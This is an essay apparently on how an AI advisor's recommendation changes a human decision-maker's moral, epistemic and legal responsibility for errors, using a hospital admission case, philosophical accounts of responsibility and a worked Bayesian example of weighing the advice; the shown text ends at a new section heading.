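# How an AI advisor changes human responsibility for errors in joint decisions

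## Responsibility, blame and error in an advised decision

An AI advisor is a computer system that recommends a course of action, or supplies relevant information, to a person who makes the final decision. A joint decision is one that a person makes after receiving such advice. When a joint decision turns out wrong, people disagree about how the advice affects the responsibility of the person who made it. One view is that the advice reduces her responsibility, because the machine contributed to the error, and the firm that built it and the institution that installed it were also involved. The opposite view is that the advice adds to her responsibility, because she had more information than someone deciding alone. A third possibility is that the effect depends on whether she followed the advice.

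A hospital case illustrates most of the issues. Late in a shift, a doctor must decide whether to admit a patient or send him home. His symptoms could be trivial or early signs of a serious illness. An AI advisor that has processed his record recommends admission. The doctor can follow the recommendation and admit him or override it and send him home, and either choice can end well or badly.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
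|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows (admits) | The patient worsens overnight and the ward staff treat him in time | The patient needed no treatment and catches an infection on the ward |
| Doctor overrides (sends home) | The patient recovers at home | The patient worsens at home and comes back too late |

The two bad outcomes differ in who was wrong and in how badly the patient is harmed. If the doctor follows the system's recommendation and the patient suffers for it, both she and the system were wrong, whereas if she overrides it and the patient suffers, only she was wrong, and she had the correct recommendation on her screen. The harms also differ, because a needless admission usually harms a patient less than a missed illness. To isolate the effect of following or overriding advice, a study has to hold the harm fixed and change the recommendation, by comparing a doctor who sends a sick patient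 home against the system's advice with one who sends the same patient home because the system recommended it.

A bad outcome is also different from a bad decision. Imagine two doctors who override the same recommendation on the same evidence; one patient recovers and the other dies. Philosophers use the term moral luck for cases where factors outside a person's control affect how she can be morally judged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* illustrates it with two assassins, one of whom misses because a bird deflects the bullet. Some philosophers think the one who missed is less blameworthy. Others think the two are equally to blame if their motives and intentions were the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Michael Zimmerman denies that even foreseen consequences add to the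 blame a person earns by deciding to do wrong. The dispute is open, but it shows why the word "error" needs care. An error is a decision that turned out wrong, and a doctor can make one without being at fault.

### Kinds of responsibility

The doctor is causally responsible for the patient's decline if sending him home helped cause it. She is morally responsible for it if it is appropriate to blame her (or to praise her, had things gone well). Someone can be causally but not morally responsible, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect.

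She is answerable if the patient's family may rightly ask her to explain why she sent him home. Being answerable implies no blame, as the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, in *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era?*, points out; whether blame follows depends on how good her answer is. (Other philosophers use "answerability" for something closer to moral responsibility itself.)

A doctor is legally liable if a court can make her pay for the harm. A doctor who gave the care that a competent colleague would have given is usually not liable, even if the patient was harmed. Medical Economics (2025) reported the view of Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, that physicians and hospitals bear the liability under current law. We can infer little from this about what either morally deserves.

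Finally, she is epistemically responsible for her belief that the patient was well enough to go. She must answer for how she formed it, including whether she had good grounds for distrusting the system. Advice affects this kind of responsibility most directly, because the doctor now has to judge the recommendation as well as the patient.

### Control, knowledge and excuses

Philosophers usually name two conditions for being morally responsible for an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes them as individually necessary and jointly sufficient. The control condition requires that the person acted with enough freedom. The knowledge (or epistemic) condition requires that her state of mind made it proper to hold her to account. Some philosophers treat the knowledge condition as part of the control condition, because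 they think nobody controls what she does not know she is doing.

The knowledge condition has up to four parts. The doctor must be aware of what she is doing (that she is discharging this patient, for example, and not completing some other form). She must be aware of its moral significance, or at least of the features that would make it wrong, such as the danger to the patient. She must foresee the consequences, or be able to. On some accounts, she must also believe that she has an alternative. Philosophers also dispute whether the awareness must be conscious at the time. Suppose she read the system's recommendation at the start of the evening and had forgotten it by midnight. Those who require conscious awareness would say she acted in ignorance of it, and would then ask whether the ignorance was her own fault. Their opponents reply that a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and feeds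 him the wrong food still seems blameworthy.

An excuse blocks blame for someone who acted wrongly. If the laboratory swapped two blood samples and the doctor had no way to tell, her ignorance excuses her. If the right result had been on her screen for an hour and she never opened it, most philosophers would say her ignorance does not excuse her, because she caused it.

An exemption, by contrast, removes a being from the class of those who can be blamed at all, as with a very young child. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) notes that the dominant philosophical accounts place computers outside that class. If those accounts are right, no moral responsibility can pass to the advisor itself, so any that the doctor loses must fall on the makers, the hospital or nobody. Kiener calls the last case a responsibility gap and argues that AI tends to create such gaps, because people often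 lack both control over what a system does and insight into why it does it. The lack of control applies more to a self-driving car than to the hospital, where the doctor still decides. But the lack of insight applies to her too, since she may have no way to find out why the system recommends admission.

Advice does not reduce control on the simplest account, because the person advised can still choose either option. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed a more demanding account, in which control depends on whether the process behind an action responds to reasons. A doctor who would admit anyone the system told her to admit, whatever she saw at the bedside, has weaker control in that sense, though perhaps by her own choice.

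Faas and colleagues tested what happens when people lose options. Their 274 participants watched a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, each with six possible responses, and software let them choose from six, four, two or only one. In the last round every response led to a crash. Participants with a single option felt less responsible than the rest, and they also reported knowing less and contributing less to the crash. The researchers found no significant difference between having two, four and six options. Feeling responsible therefore seems to depend on having some real choice, and much less on the number of options. The participants were not trained overseers and no real drone was at stake, and feeling responsible does not prove that someone is responsible. The researchers also warn about pseudo-choices, where a second option exists but could not help. If a hospital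 disciplined every doctor who pressed a "send home" button against advice, the button would be close to a pseudo-choice.

### What the doctor is responsible for, and whom people blame

Responsibility and blame are easy to confuse. Whether the doctor is responsible for the patient's decline depends on her control, her knowledge and what she did. Whom people blame also depends on what they have heard, whom they can identify and what they believe about machines. A family may blame a doctor who had every excuse, or spare one who admitted the patient on a recommendation she had good reason to think worthless, because her decision matched the recommendation. An experiment in which observers blame doctors more severely for overriding the AI is therefore evidence about blame. Using it as evidence about responsibility requires a further argument that the observers were responding to a real difference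 in responsibility.

Some philosophers would resist so clean a separation, though the distinction survives in a weaker form. P. F. Strawson, in a 1962 paper that shaped much of the later debate, explained responsibility through the resentment and gratitude that people feel towards one another. On one reading, he thought there were no independent facts about responsibility for these practices to get right. R. Jay Wallace also thinks that such facts depend on human practices, but he holds that the practices commit people to fairness, which gives participants grounds to criticise a particular act of blame. Blame can also rest on plain mistakes, such as the belief that the system recommended discharge when it recommended the opposite.

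Blame can also go wrong because of who is doing the blaming. Philosophers speak of standing: a hospital manager who routinely ignored the same system's warnings may have no business blaming the doctor for ignoring this one, even if she deserves blame from somebody. (This too is contested; some philosophers think the hypocrite's fault lies elsewhere and the blame itself may still do good.)

### Amplification and shifting

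Amplification is the claim that the doctor bears more responsibility for an error than she would have without the advice. Shifting is the claim that part of her responsibility passes to the system, its makers or the hospital that deployed it. Whether the two claims conflict depends on whether the total amount of responsibility for an error is fixed.

Let *d* be the doctor's responsibility for an error had she decided without the system, and *d′* her responsibility for the same error with it. Let *s* be the part that passes from her to others. If the system sifts years of old test results that she would otherwise have read herself, a slip in the sifting may now fall to its makers. Let *a* be any responsibility that the advice gives her and that she would not otherwise have had, for example for relying on a system that she knew to be poor with patients of this kind. Then

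*d′* = *d* − *s* + *a*

Shifting occurs when *s* is above zero, and amplification occurs when *a* is larger than *s*. Both occur when *a* > *s* > 0, which means that some of the doctor's old responsibility has gone elsewhere but she has gained more than she lost. These quantities have no established units, and the letters only show the direction of change.

Suppose the AI advisor shifts an amount *s* of the doctor's responsibility for an error to others, such as its makers, and also amplifies hers by *a*. The others may also take on new responsibility *b*, say for selling a badly tested product. The total then rises by *a* + *b*. If the total is fixed, *a* and *b* must both be zero, and any shift away from the doctor leaves her with less responsibility than she had. She could end up with more only if responsibility moved from the others to her. Amplification and shifting therefore exclude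 each other if the total is fixed. If the total can rise, both can happen together, or the makers can become responsible (*b* is above zero) while the doctor's responsibility does not change.

The assumption that responsibility is a fixed sum is hard to defend. Suppose any senior doctor at a hospital can discharge a patient, and two of them, each unaware of the other, sign the form for a man who is plainly too ill to leave. Either signature would have sent him home. If responsibility were a fixed sum, each doctor would be half as responsible as she would have been alone, even though her colleague's mistake changed nothing about her own act. The case is less clear if the hospital requires both signatures. Each doctor then only contributed to the discharge, and perhaps each is less responsible for it. But she would be less responsible because her own act played a smaller part, and that part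 would be just as small if a software fault, rather than a guilty colleague, had supplied the second signature.

The difficulty gets worse when many people are involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Christopher Kutz's example of the Allied bombing of Dresden, which involved far more aircraft than were needed to destroy the city. Each pilot could plausibly say that his own bombs made no difference. Kutz concludes that in such cases one should look at the pilots' overlapping intentions to take part rather than the size of each pilot's causal contribution.

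Damages can be apportioned because an injured patient's loss is a fixed amount, and the doctor need not pay again what the manufacturer has already paid. Some of the intuition that responsibility is also a fixed amount to be divided may come from this.

Researchers can also build into a questionnaire the assumption that one party's responsibility rises as another's falls. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, used a single scale on which 0 made the decision-maker fully responsible and 100 the advisor, so no answer could raise both (they measured punishment separately). Faas and colleagues asked about the overseer, the system and the developer separately. Overseers who had only one option rated themselves as less responsible, but their rating of the developer did not change. The paper's abstract reports no change in the system's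 rating either, but its results section reports a significant difference. At least between overseer and developer, participants did not treat one party's loss of responsibility as the other's gain.

### More or less than what?

Calling someone "more responsible" for an error requires a comparison. The most natural one is with the same doctor making the same mistake with the same patient, but without a recommendation. Comparing an error made by following advice with one made by overriding it cannot replace that comparison. If observers blame the overriding doctor more, the advice may have raised the blame for overriding, lowered the blame for following, or both. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities only by including the unadvised case.

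That comparison also depends on which unadvised doctor we choose. The system may have found a pattern in the old test results that the advised doctor would have missed. In that case, she knew more when she sent the patient home than a doctor who had no system and never saw the pattern, and the knowledge condition alone could make her more responsible. But she knew no more than a doctor who spotted the pattern unaided, so any difference in responsibility between those two must come from the recommendation itself.

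A second comparison is with a human advisor, such as a colleague who looks at the same record and says "admit him". This separates the effect of taking advice from the effect of taking it from a machine. The colleague can explain herself and, unlike the system on the dominant accounts, can deserve blame. The remaining comparison is with a tool that involves no AI, such as a printed chart on which the doctor adds up points for age and symptoms and reads off "admit". If overriding the chart changes the doctor's responsibility as much as overriding the system does, the finding applies to decision aids in general. The experiment by Leib and colleagues covers the first two comparisons in one design, with no advice, human advice and AI advice. It has no plain tool, so it cannot show whether people respond differently to AI advice than to the chart.

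## The argument that advice increases the user's responsibility

The most developed argument that advice increases the user's responsibility comes from Constantinescu, Vică and colleagues (2022), in *Blame It on the AI?*. They discuss artificial moral advisors, hypothetical apps that would give their owners personalised advice on moral questions. They conclude that such an app cannot, now or in the foreseeable future, be morally responsible for what its user does, and that a user who thinks a decision through with its help may be more responsible for it than if she had decided alone. Much of the reasoning also applies to the doctor and her hospital system, because much of what a moral advisor offers is information about the situation.

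### Four conditions from Aristotle

The argument starts from the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where Aristotle asks when people deserve praise or blame. On the reading Constantinescu and colleagues defend, a person is responsible for an action if they did it voluntarily and after deliberating. Aristotle treats an action as voluntary unless it results from force, ignorance or compulsion, and he limits each of these excuses. Ignorance excuses a person only if they could not reasonably have known better and regret what happened, so a drunk person's ignorance does not excuse them. Compulsion excuses a person only if no one could have resisted the pressure, they took no pleasure in the act, and refusing would have done more harm.

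Constantinescu and colleagues restate this as four conditions and put a question to each.

| Condition | Question | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Causation | Did you cause the outcome through an action that you started and controlled? | The wind drives a ship and its crew off course |
| Freedom | Did you act from your own will, without physical or psychological coercion? | A tyrant threatens to kill a man's family unless he does something shameful |
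| Knowledge | Do you know the relevant details of the situation? | Someone gives a thirsty person a drink without knowing that it contains poison |
| Deliberation | Can you weigh the moral significance of your action? | A small child acts on impulse |

Causation and freedom make up what philosophers usually call the control condition, and knowledge and deliberation make up the epistemic condition. Constantinescu and colleagues put causation and freedom first because something that fails on either is not an agent at all, so it cannot be a moral agent however much it knows. They think that debates about AI often skip this step, because people find it easier to credit a machine with knowledge than with acting on its own initiative. They write the conditions out as a flowchart and as a few lines of code, which they call the Moral Responsibility Test. Under this test, someone is a responsible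 agent if and only if she meets all four conditions.

It is hard to see how a yes-or-no test could show that someone is more or less responsible, so they give the test two uses. It can determine whether a kind of being is a moral agent, and ordinary adults pass. It can also show that an adult who would normally pass fell short on a particular occasion and is therefore less responsible for what she did then. They say they cannot give a formula for degrees of responsibility, and they describe the conditions as rules of thumb.

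The deliberation condition is also ambiguous. The code first describes it as acting on the basis of deliberation, but its test is whether the person has the *capacity* to evaluate her action. A doctor who sends a patient home without thinking has that capacity but does not use it. If capacity is what counts, advice can hardly make a competent adult more responsible on this condition, since she already had the capacity. The argument for amplification needs the first reading, on which people can deliberate well or badly in a particular case.

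### Why the advisor fails the test

The main example adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident and left no instructions. If the doctors do nothing, Zack will die and his organs will save three people. If they intervene, he has a chance of surviving for another ten years with a low quality of life. Zack always called himself a utilitarian and put other people's interests before his own. Adam does not know what to do, and a friend who works in IT suggests an artificial moral advisor. Its training data include the philosophy and ethics journals, and moral experts have built in some basic constraints. Adam enters his own values, the advisor makes a suggestion, and he acts on it.

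Constantinescu and colleagues argue that the app does not meet the causal condition for responsibility because Adam set the purpose, chose to use the app and gave the doctors their answer. The app is an instrument in a chain of events that he began, even if its advice made one choice more likely. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a paper on language models as counsellors, calls the thought "I can ignore it whenever I want" an illusion of control, because AI advice systematically influences decisions, especially under uncertainty. Adam is extremely uncertain. But Constantinescu and colleagues already allow for influence, and Adam is much more like a voter who chooses freely after reading an article praising a candidate than one who is coerced by a death threat.

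They place the app closer to the threatened voter, and so consider it not free, because it works from data and preferences that people gave it and cannot choose its own goals. I would not put much weight on the comparison with a threat, since nobody is coercing the app and people do not choose their upbringing either. But humans do decide what task the app performs.

They argue that the app fails on knowledge because it depends on what its user tells it. It cannot have all the relevant details of Zack's history unless someone volunteers them or the designers set it up to ask the right questions. A human advisor would draw on her own life to work out what to ask. The app also fails on deliberation, because weighing a moral choice takes practical wisdom. Aristotle thought people acquire this wisdom through experience of particular cases, and the app has none.

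### From better informed to more blameworthy

If the app cannot be responsible, Adam cannot hand his responsibility over to it, but this does not show that his responsibility has grown. To argue that a user's responsibility can grow, Constantinescu and colleagues consider a different user, a researcher who must choose among five possible lines of experiment, each with moral implications for society. Her app lays out each line's implications and likely outcomes, then discusses them with her under several ethical frameworks. She decides how much weight each consideration deserves and makes the choice herself.

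The argument about her can be set out as follows:

1. Moral responsibility comes in degrees. The more fully someone meets the four conditions, the more responsible she is for what she does.
2. The advice gives the researcher more knowledge of the circumstances and helps her to deliberate about them.
3. The advice does not weaken her causation or freedom, because she still starts the action and nobody forces her.
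4. She therefore meets the conditions more fully than she would have without the advice.
5. Responsibility is not a fixed amount, so hers can grow without anyone else's shrinking.
6. She is therefore more blameworthy if she decides wrongly, and more praiseworthy if she decides well, than someone who decided without the advice.

Constantinescu and colleagues leave the third premise mostly implicit. For the fifth, they quote Michael Zimmerman, who wrote in 1985 that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". Without this premise, the researcher could become more responsible only if another person became less responsible, because the app has no responsibility to lose.

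The conclusion applies to enabling use, where the advisor organises information and questions the user but she deliberates herself. Adam used the app to avoid deliberating, so although he remains responsible for the decision about his father, these premises give no reason to think that the app made him more responsible.

The premises also do not specify whether the user followed the advisor's recommendation. The researcher's app may not recommend anything. If it did, she would be more responsible for an error whether she followed the recommendation or overrode it. The argument therefore gives her no reason to prefer following, and Constantinescu and colleagues do not claim that it does. That conclusion would need a separate argument that overriding is more blameworthy than following.

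The argument also doesn't establish amplification in the full sense, which requires the advice to add more responsibility to the user than passes to others. Constantinescu and colleagues argue that the advice adds some responsibility and that none passes to the app, but they explicitly set aside how responsibility is divided among the humans involved. Suppose the app's makers left a well-known danger off the researcher's map, and she would have found it herself in an afternoon's reading. Some of her responsibility for missing it may then pass to them, so her responsibility could increase or decrease overall.

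### When the advice supplies the wrong knowledge, or none

More knowledge makes someone more blameworthy for an error only if it concerns what made the decision wrong. If the researcher's app describes forty possible consequences of an experiment but misses the one that causes harm, she knows far more than an unadvised colleague, but nothing more about the danger that mattered. She may even have a better excuse than he does, because she looked carefully and had some reason to think the search was complete. The second premise should therefore be narrowed to the claim that advice adds to the user's responsibility for a particular harm when it makes her more aware of the features of her choice that led to it.

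Even an opaque recommendation can pass this narrower test. If the hospital system displays "admit" without giving reasons, the doctor doesn't learn what is wrong with her patient, but she does learn something about his risk. Suppose that one in ten patients with his symptoms is seriously ill, and that the system recommends admission for 80 per cent of the ill ones and 20 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 such patients, it will flag 80 of the 100 who are ill and 180 of the 900 who are not. About 31 per cent of the 260 flagged patients are ill, so the recommendation roughly triples the probability of serious illness that the doctor should assign to her patient.

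If she knows those rates and sends him home anyway, she does so knowing that the danger is much greater. If she has no idea how often the system is right, its recommendation gives her little more than a reason to look again. An opaque recommendation can therefore help satisfy the knowledge condition, but it adds very little to her deliberation because it gives her nothing to weigh except its own reliability.

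A wrong recommendation can reduce the user's responsibility. Faas and colleagues warn that erroneous decision support might undermine the genuine moral responsibility that human oversight is supposed to secure. If the system tells a doctor that a sick patient is well, and she has good grounds for believing it, she is further from meeting the knowledge condition than she was before she saw the recommendation. The first premise then implies that she is less responsible for the error. Constantinescu and colleagues do not discuss this case, but the conclusion follows from their account of degrees of responsibility.

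### Consulting as a sign of care

People normally think better of someone who asked for advice before a difficult decision. A doctor who checks the system, reads the record again and then makes a mistake seems less blameworthy than one who went with her first impression. The argument appears to imply that the careful doctor is more to blame, because she knew more.

One reply is that the researcher's care in consulting the app improves our assessment of how she made her decision, while the knowledge she gained affects our assessment of what she chose. Suppose she learns from the app that one experiment would make it easier for governments to track dissidents, and picks it anyway because it will make her famous. Having consulted the app makes her more to blame, because she can no longer say that she did not realise the danger.

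But now suppose she picks the same experiment after thinking hard about the risk and mistakenly concluding that the medical benefits outweigh it. She owns that decision more fully than someone who never knew of the risk, and people can reasonably expect her to explain it. She doesn't necessarily deserve more blame, though, because blame also depends on how bad her reasons were and how far she fell short of what people could expect of her. An honest mistake in a close case may involve very little of either. I think someone can therefore be more responsible without being more blameworthy, which the sixth line of the argument doesn't account for. The argument still holds for *knowing* or *careless* errors, which advice makes worse.

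### People who could have asked

Two doctors with access to the same system see identical patients. One reads the system's recommendation and sends the patient home, while the other sends the patient home without opening the system. If using the advisor is what adds responsibility, the second doctor avoids that added responsibility by not looking, which can't be right.

The text of *Blame It on the AI?* contains the materials for a better answer. It holds people to what they could reasonably have known in the circumstances, and it explains the extra blame by the fact that users "had access to extra support". The second doctor had access too. On this reading the availability of advice raises responsibility, and non-users are less responsible only if they had no advisor to consult or no good reason to consult one. (The explanation of extra praise is different: the user deserves it for having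 made good sense of the support, which a non-user obviously has not done.)

Some difference between the doctors may remain. The first acted against a warning she had read, while the second was negligent. Many people consider it worse to take a known risk than to fail to find out about one, but the first doctor at least checked. Either way, the comparison with "non-users" in the original argument is too simple. If a hospital installs a good system that takes ten seconds to consult, doctors who ignore it may become more responsible for their errors, as may those who use it, whereas ignoring a system that is slow or usually wrong may be no fault.

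### Advisors that inspire and advisors that act as authorities

In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), two of whom co-wrote the 2022 argument, examine how enabling use differs from Adam's. They distinguish learning by deference from learning by inspiration. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining and she takes his word for it, she learns by deference. If he points at the window and she sees the rain for herself, she learns by inspiration. Her belief rests on his reliability in the first case and on her own eyesight in the second.

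Deference is often sensible. For example, we have to rely on other people to know who was emperor of Byzantium when Constantinople fell. But Landes and colleagues think deference works badly in moral matters, for three kinds of reason. First, someone who knows that an action is wrong but not why will struggle with a slightly different case. Second, people owe it to their community to use their own moral judgment, partly because that is how a community catches its authorities' errors. Third, virtue takes practice, which people don't get when they defer.

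They therefore divide advisors into authority machines, whose advice the user is meant to accept at face value, and inspiration machines, which help her make up her own mind. The difference depends on whether the user treats the output as something to think about, not only on whether the advisor makes statements or asks questions. "Are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" can work as an instruction, while a flat assertion that the steak is right because it will bring the most pleasure can prompt someone to examine why she orders meat. An inspiration machine has to be credible enough that the user finds its output worth considering, but not so authoritative that she stops thinking for herself.

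Landes and colleagues sort the existing proposals accordingly. In exhaustive models, people leave moral decisions entirely to the machine. In auxiliary models, such as Adam's app, the user enters her values at the start and the machine works out what they require. Both count as authority machines, because the user never has to question her values or follow the reasoning. Socratic models prompt the user to explain what she means by a word, whether two of her claims conflict and why she thinks one reason is the best. Landes and colleagues favour Socratic models and iSAGE, a proposed language model that would infer a person's changing values from her past decisions and present them to her.

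Landes and colleagues ask whether advisors make people morally better, and do not say how each type affects responsibility. But their distinction between inspiration machines and authority machines fits the four conditions well. An inspiration machine can help with both knowledge and deliberation, as the argument for amplification requires. An authority machine may add to the user's knowledge by telling her a relevant fact, but leave her deliberation unchanged. Over several years it could make her deliberation worse. Landes and colleagues call this moral deskilling and compare it to how people who always navigate by GPS lose their sense of direction. If the advisor stops working, a user who has become dependent in this way is no better off than before she used it, and perhaps worse off.

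If Adam deliberates less than the researcher, the first premise makes him less responsible than she is, so he seems to benefit from not thinking. The natural reply is that his failure to think was voluntary. He could have asked the app for its reasons or talked to people who knew his father, and he can be blamed for not doing so, as Aristotle blames the drunk man for his ignorance. This reply is weaker for a doctor whose hospital gives her two minutes per patient and a screen that shows only "admit". Whether she deliberates is largely up to whoever designed the system and set her timetable.

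We also cannot assume enabling use. In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) expect people to react to such advice very differently from how its proponents anticipate. Landes and colleagues concede that thinking through moral questions is tiring, that people dislike having their inconsistencies pointed out, and that users generally want assistants to make choices easier. The argument for amplification may therefore hold for the researcher but apply to only a minority of users.

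### Whether the conclusion depends on what the advisor lacks

Some of the reasons for denying that an AI advisor has knowledge and can deliberate are weaker now than they were in 2022. It was reasonable then to picture an app that knew only what its user typed in and asked only scripted questions. Language models in 2026 ask unscripted follow-up questions, read long case files and give reasons for their recommendations. Such a system could ask Adam what his father used to say about organ donation. It might still miss something important, but so might a human advisor, and neither can question the father while he is in a coma.

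The other part of the denial concerns experience and practical wisdom, and better performance does not refute it. If deliberation requires a life in which one has made moral choices and lived with them, a system can give excellent advice without deliberating. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), take the similarly demanding view that machines would still not seem to qualify as moral agents even if they had the relevant control and knowledge. But it is hard to say what evidence could count against such a view. Landes and colleagues describe language models in their conclusion as "a distinctly new type of moral agent", though they do not argue for the description, and it is hard to reconcile with what two of them had written in 2022.

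The conclusion about users does not depend on the advisor's moral status, which none of the six steps above mentions. A wise aunt would easily pass the Moral Responsibility Test, and if she explained the implications of all five experiments to the researcher, the researcher would be better informed and better able to deliberate, just as she would be with an AI advisor. Since responsibility is not a fixed amount, the aunt's responsibility for giving bad advice would not automatically reduce the researcher's responsibility for acting on it. The same would hold for an AI system that turned out to be a moral agent. Showing that the system is not a moral agent does not guarantee that the user keeps all her responsibility, since she may still have an excuse.

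For this reason, the disagreement with philosophers who think artificial systems could be responsible matters less for the user than it seems to. Christian List argues from the case of corporations in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people, an inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. Many philosophers conclude that the company itself should have been held responsible. List sees no reason in principle to treat electronic systems differently.

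He proposes three conditions for an entity to be fit to be held responsible. It must be able to make normative judgments about its choices and respond to them, have the information needed to assess those choices (or reasonable access to it), and control which option it takes. He thought that existing AI systems fell short, mostly on normative judgment, but that this could change. He also argues that having human designers does not by itself rule out an AI system's responsibility, since parents shape their children and are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. Constantinescu and colleagues reply that even future autonomous systems would fail their test.

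List's argument is mainly about autonomous systems, and it applies less directly to an advisor whose user makes the final decision. Even for autonomous systems, he holds that an operator who acts knowingly, willingly and without coercion can be responsible for what they do. A doctor who acts on an AI's recommendation has at least as large a role as that operator. List wants regulators to permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible, so that nobody can avoid responsibility by saying that "the algorithm did it". Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, objects that requiring AI to be moral is too onerous.

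Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, draws instead on the view that holding someone responsible comes before being responsible, so the question is partly which practices make sense. People already fine corporations without supposing that they can feel remorse, and might correct or sanction an AI system in a similar way. He accepts that this departs from the robust responsibility people ascribe to one another. In a later clarification, he also grants that AI systems are not close enough to humans in kind. His proposal is compatible with much of what Constantinescu and colleagues say, because a system that people can usefully sanction need not deserve blame.

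In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, the philosopher of technology Jan Wasserziehr argues that even talking about AI as a moral agent is dangerous, because treating it as one makes it easier for the companies behind it to dodge responsibility. This is an objection to a practice and does not show that List is wrong about what future systems could be. It also relies on people reasoning as if responsibility were a fixed amount, so that assigning some to the machine leaves less for its maker. If Zimmerman is right, they should not reason that way, but a company's lawyers would have a strong incentive to encourage it.

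## When a person is at fault for believing or doubting the system

A doctor is responsible for how she treats an AI system's recommendation, regardless of what the system's makers are responsible for. She can be at fault for trusting it too much or for doubting it without good reason. What counts as too much trust or unjustified doubt depends on whether she should treat the recommendation as evidence, a peer's opinion or an authority's judgment.

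If the system's recommendation is evidence, the doctor should treat "admit" on the screen like a blood result. She needs to know roughly how often the system recommends admission for patients who turn out to be ill, and how often for patients who turn out to be well, and use those rates to adjust her own estimate of the chance that the patient is ill. She is at fault if she adjusts it by much more or much less than the rates justify.

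The doctor could instead treat the system like a colleague who read the same record and reached the opposite conclusion. Philosophers call such a colleague an epistemic peer, someone with about the same evidence and ability to judge it. On the equal-weight view, the doctor should give her colleague's opinion as much weight as her own and become less confident. On the steadfast view, she may keep her opinion if she reasoned well. Either way, she would normally ask her colleague to explain, and she would be at fault for dismissing the disagreement or giving in just to end it.

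*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) uses the philosopher Arnon Keren's definition of an authority as a source whose word gives a person a reason to disregard her other evidence. For example, someone who hears from a pharmacist that two drugs are dangerous together doesn't weigh this against her own hunch that they are fine. If the system had that status, the doctor would be at fault for overriding it even if the patient recovered. But she would also be at fault for treating the system as an authority if it had not earned that status.

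### The doctor's calculation

Suppose that before looking at the screen the doctor puts the probability of serious illness at 5 per cent. The system recommends admission for 90 per cent of ill patients and 27 per cent of healthy ones, and it recommends admission for this patient. Bayes' rule gives the probability that he is ill:

P(ill | "admit") = (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.27 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.3015 ≈ 0.15

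Out of 10,000 such patients, 500 are ill and the system flags 450 of them. It also flags 2,565 of the 9,500 who are healthy. So 450 of the 3,015 flagged patients are ill, or about 15 per cent.

Admitting a patient does less expected harm than sending him home when his probability of serious illness is above *C* / (*C* + *L*), where *C* is the harm of a needless admission and *L* is the harm of a missed illness. If a missed illness is four times as bad as a needless admission, this decision threshold is 20 per cent. A doctor who reasons correctly will then send home a patient with a 15 per cent risk, even though the system recommends admission. About 15 in 100 such patients will be seriously ill, and sending them home will be an error. But the doctor's belief about the risk was the one her evidence supported, so she is not epistemically at fault.

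Two of her colleagues, who also first put the chance of illness at 5 per cent and use the same threshold, handle the recommendation badly. One ignores it. The other mistakes the share of ill patients whom the system flags for the share of flagged patients who are ill, and concludes that this man is 90 per cent likely to be ill.

| | Probability after the advice | Decision | Fault in the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
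| Updates correctly | 15% | Sends home | None |
| Ignores the advice | 5% | Sends home | Doubts too much |
| Misreads the 90 per cent | 90% | Admits | Believes too much |

The last column is the same whether or not the patient turns out to be ill. The doctor who ignored the advice is still at fault for her belief, even though she will be right 85 times in 100. At this threshold, her fault does not change what she does. If a missed illness were nine times as bad as a needless admission, the threshold would be 10 per cent, and the recommendation ought to lead her to admit the patient. If she still ignored it, she would send home a patient she should have admitted, although the patient would usually turn out not to be ill.

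The calculation assumes that among ill patients, the system is equally likely to recommend admission whatever signs the doctor has already taken into account, and that the same is true among healthy patients. That assumption fails if the system works mainly from the notes she typed. Its recommendation may then mostly reflect her own observations, and moving all the way to 15 per cent would count them twice. So a doctor can be at fault for believing a system that is accurate on average, if she should have realised that its recommendation added little to what she already knew.

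She may also not know the rates. If the system recommended admission for 60 per cent of ill patients and 50 per cent of healthy ones, its recommendation would raise the probability that a patient is ill only to about 6 per cent. If she doesn't know which kind of system she has, the hospital is partly at fault for installing it without telling her, though she could have asked.

The system may recommend admitting a patient who is probably not ill. If its designers set its threshold at 10 per cent, it will recommend admission for a patient with a 15 per cent risk, while a doctor with a threshold of 20 per cent will send him home on the same estimate. They differ only over how much risk is acceptable. The equal-weight view therefore does not require her to move much further than 15 per cent, or to treat the patient as equally likely to be ill or well, just because she concluded "send home" and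 the system concluded "admit".

Whether she would do well to treat this system as an authority also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. For 10,000 patients, following every recommendation leads to 2,565 needless admissions and 50 missed illnesses, while sending everyone home leads to 500 missed illnesses. If a missed illness is four times as bad as a needless admission, following the system does as much harm as 2,765 needless admissions, and sending everyone home does as much as 2,000. If it is nine times as bad, the totals are 3,015 and 4,500, so following the system does less harm, even though its accuracy is the same in both cases.

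Pozzi and colleagues report that the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch take a stronger position. They hold that a practitioner who meets her epistemic obligations will align her verdict with that of a superior AI system, although practical know-how that is hard to put into words may help explain how she can be *excused* for departing from it. But the doctor who overrides at 15 per cent needs no excuse unless the system already takes in everything she knows and applies the right threshold.

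### Advice without reasons

The doctor based her calculation entirely on the system's record. She did not know why it recommended admitting this man, and medical ethicists disagree about how much that matters.

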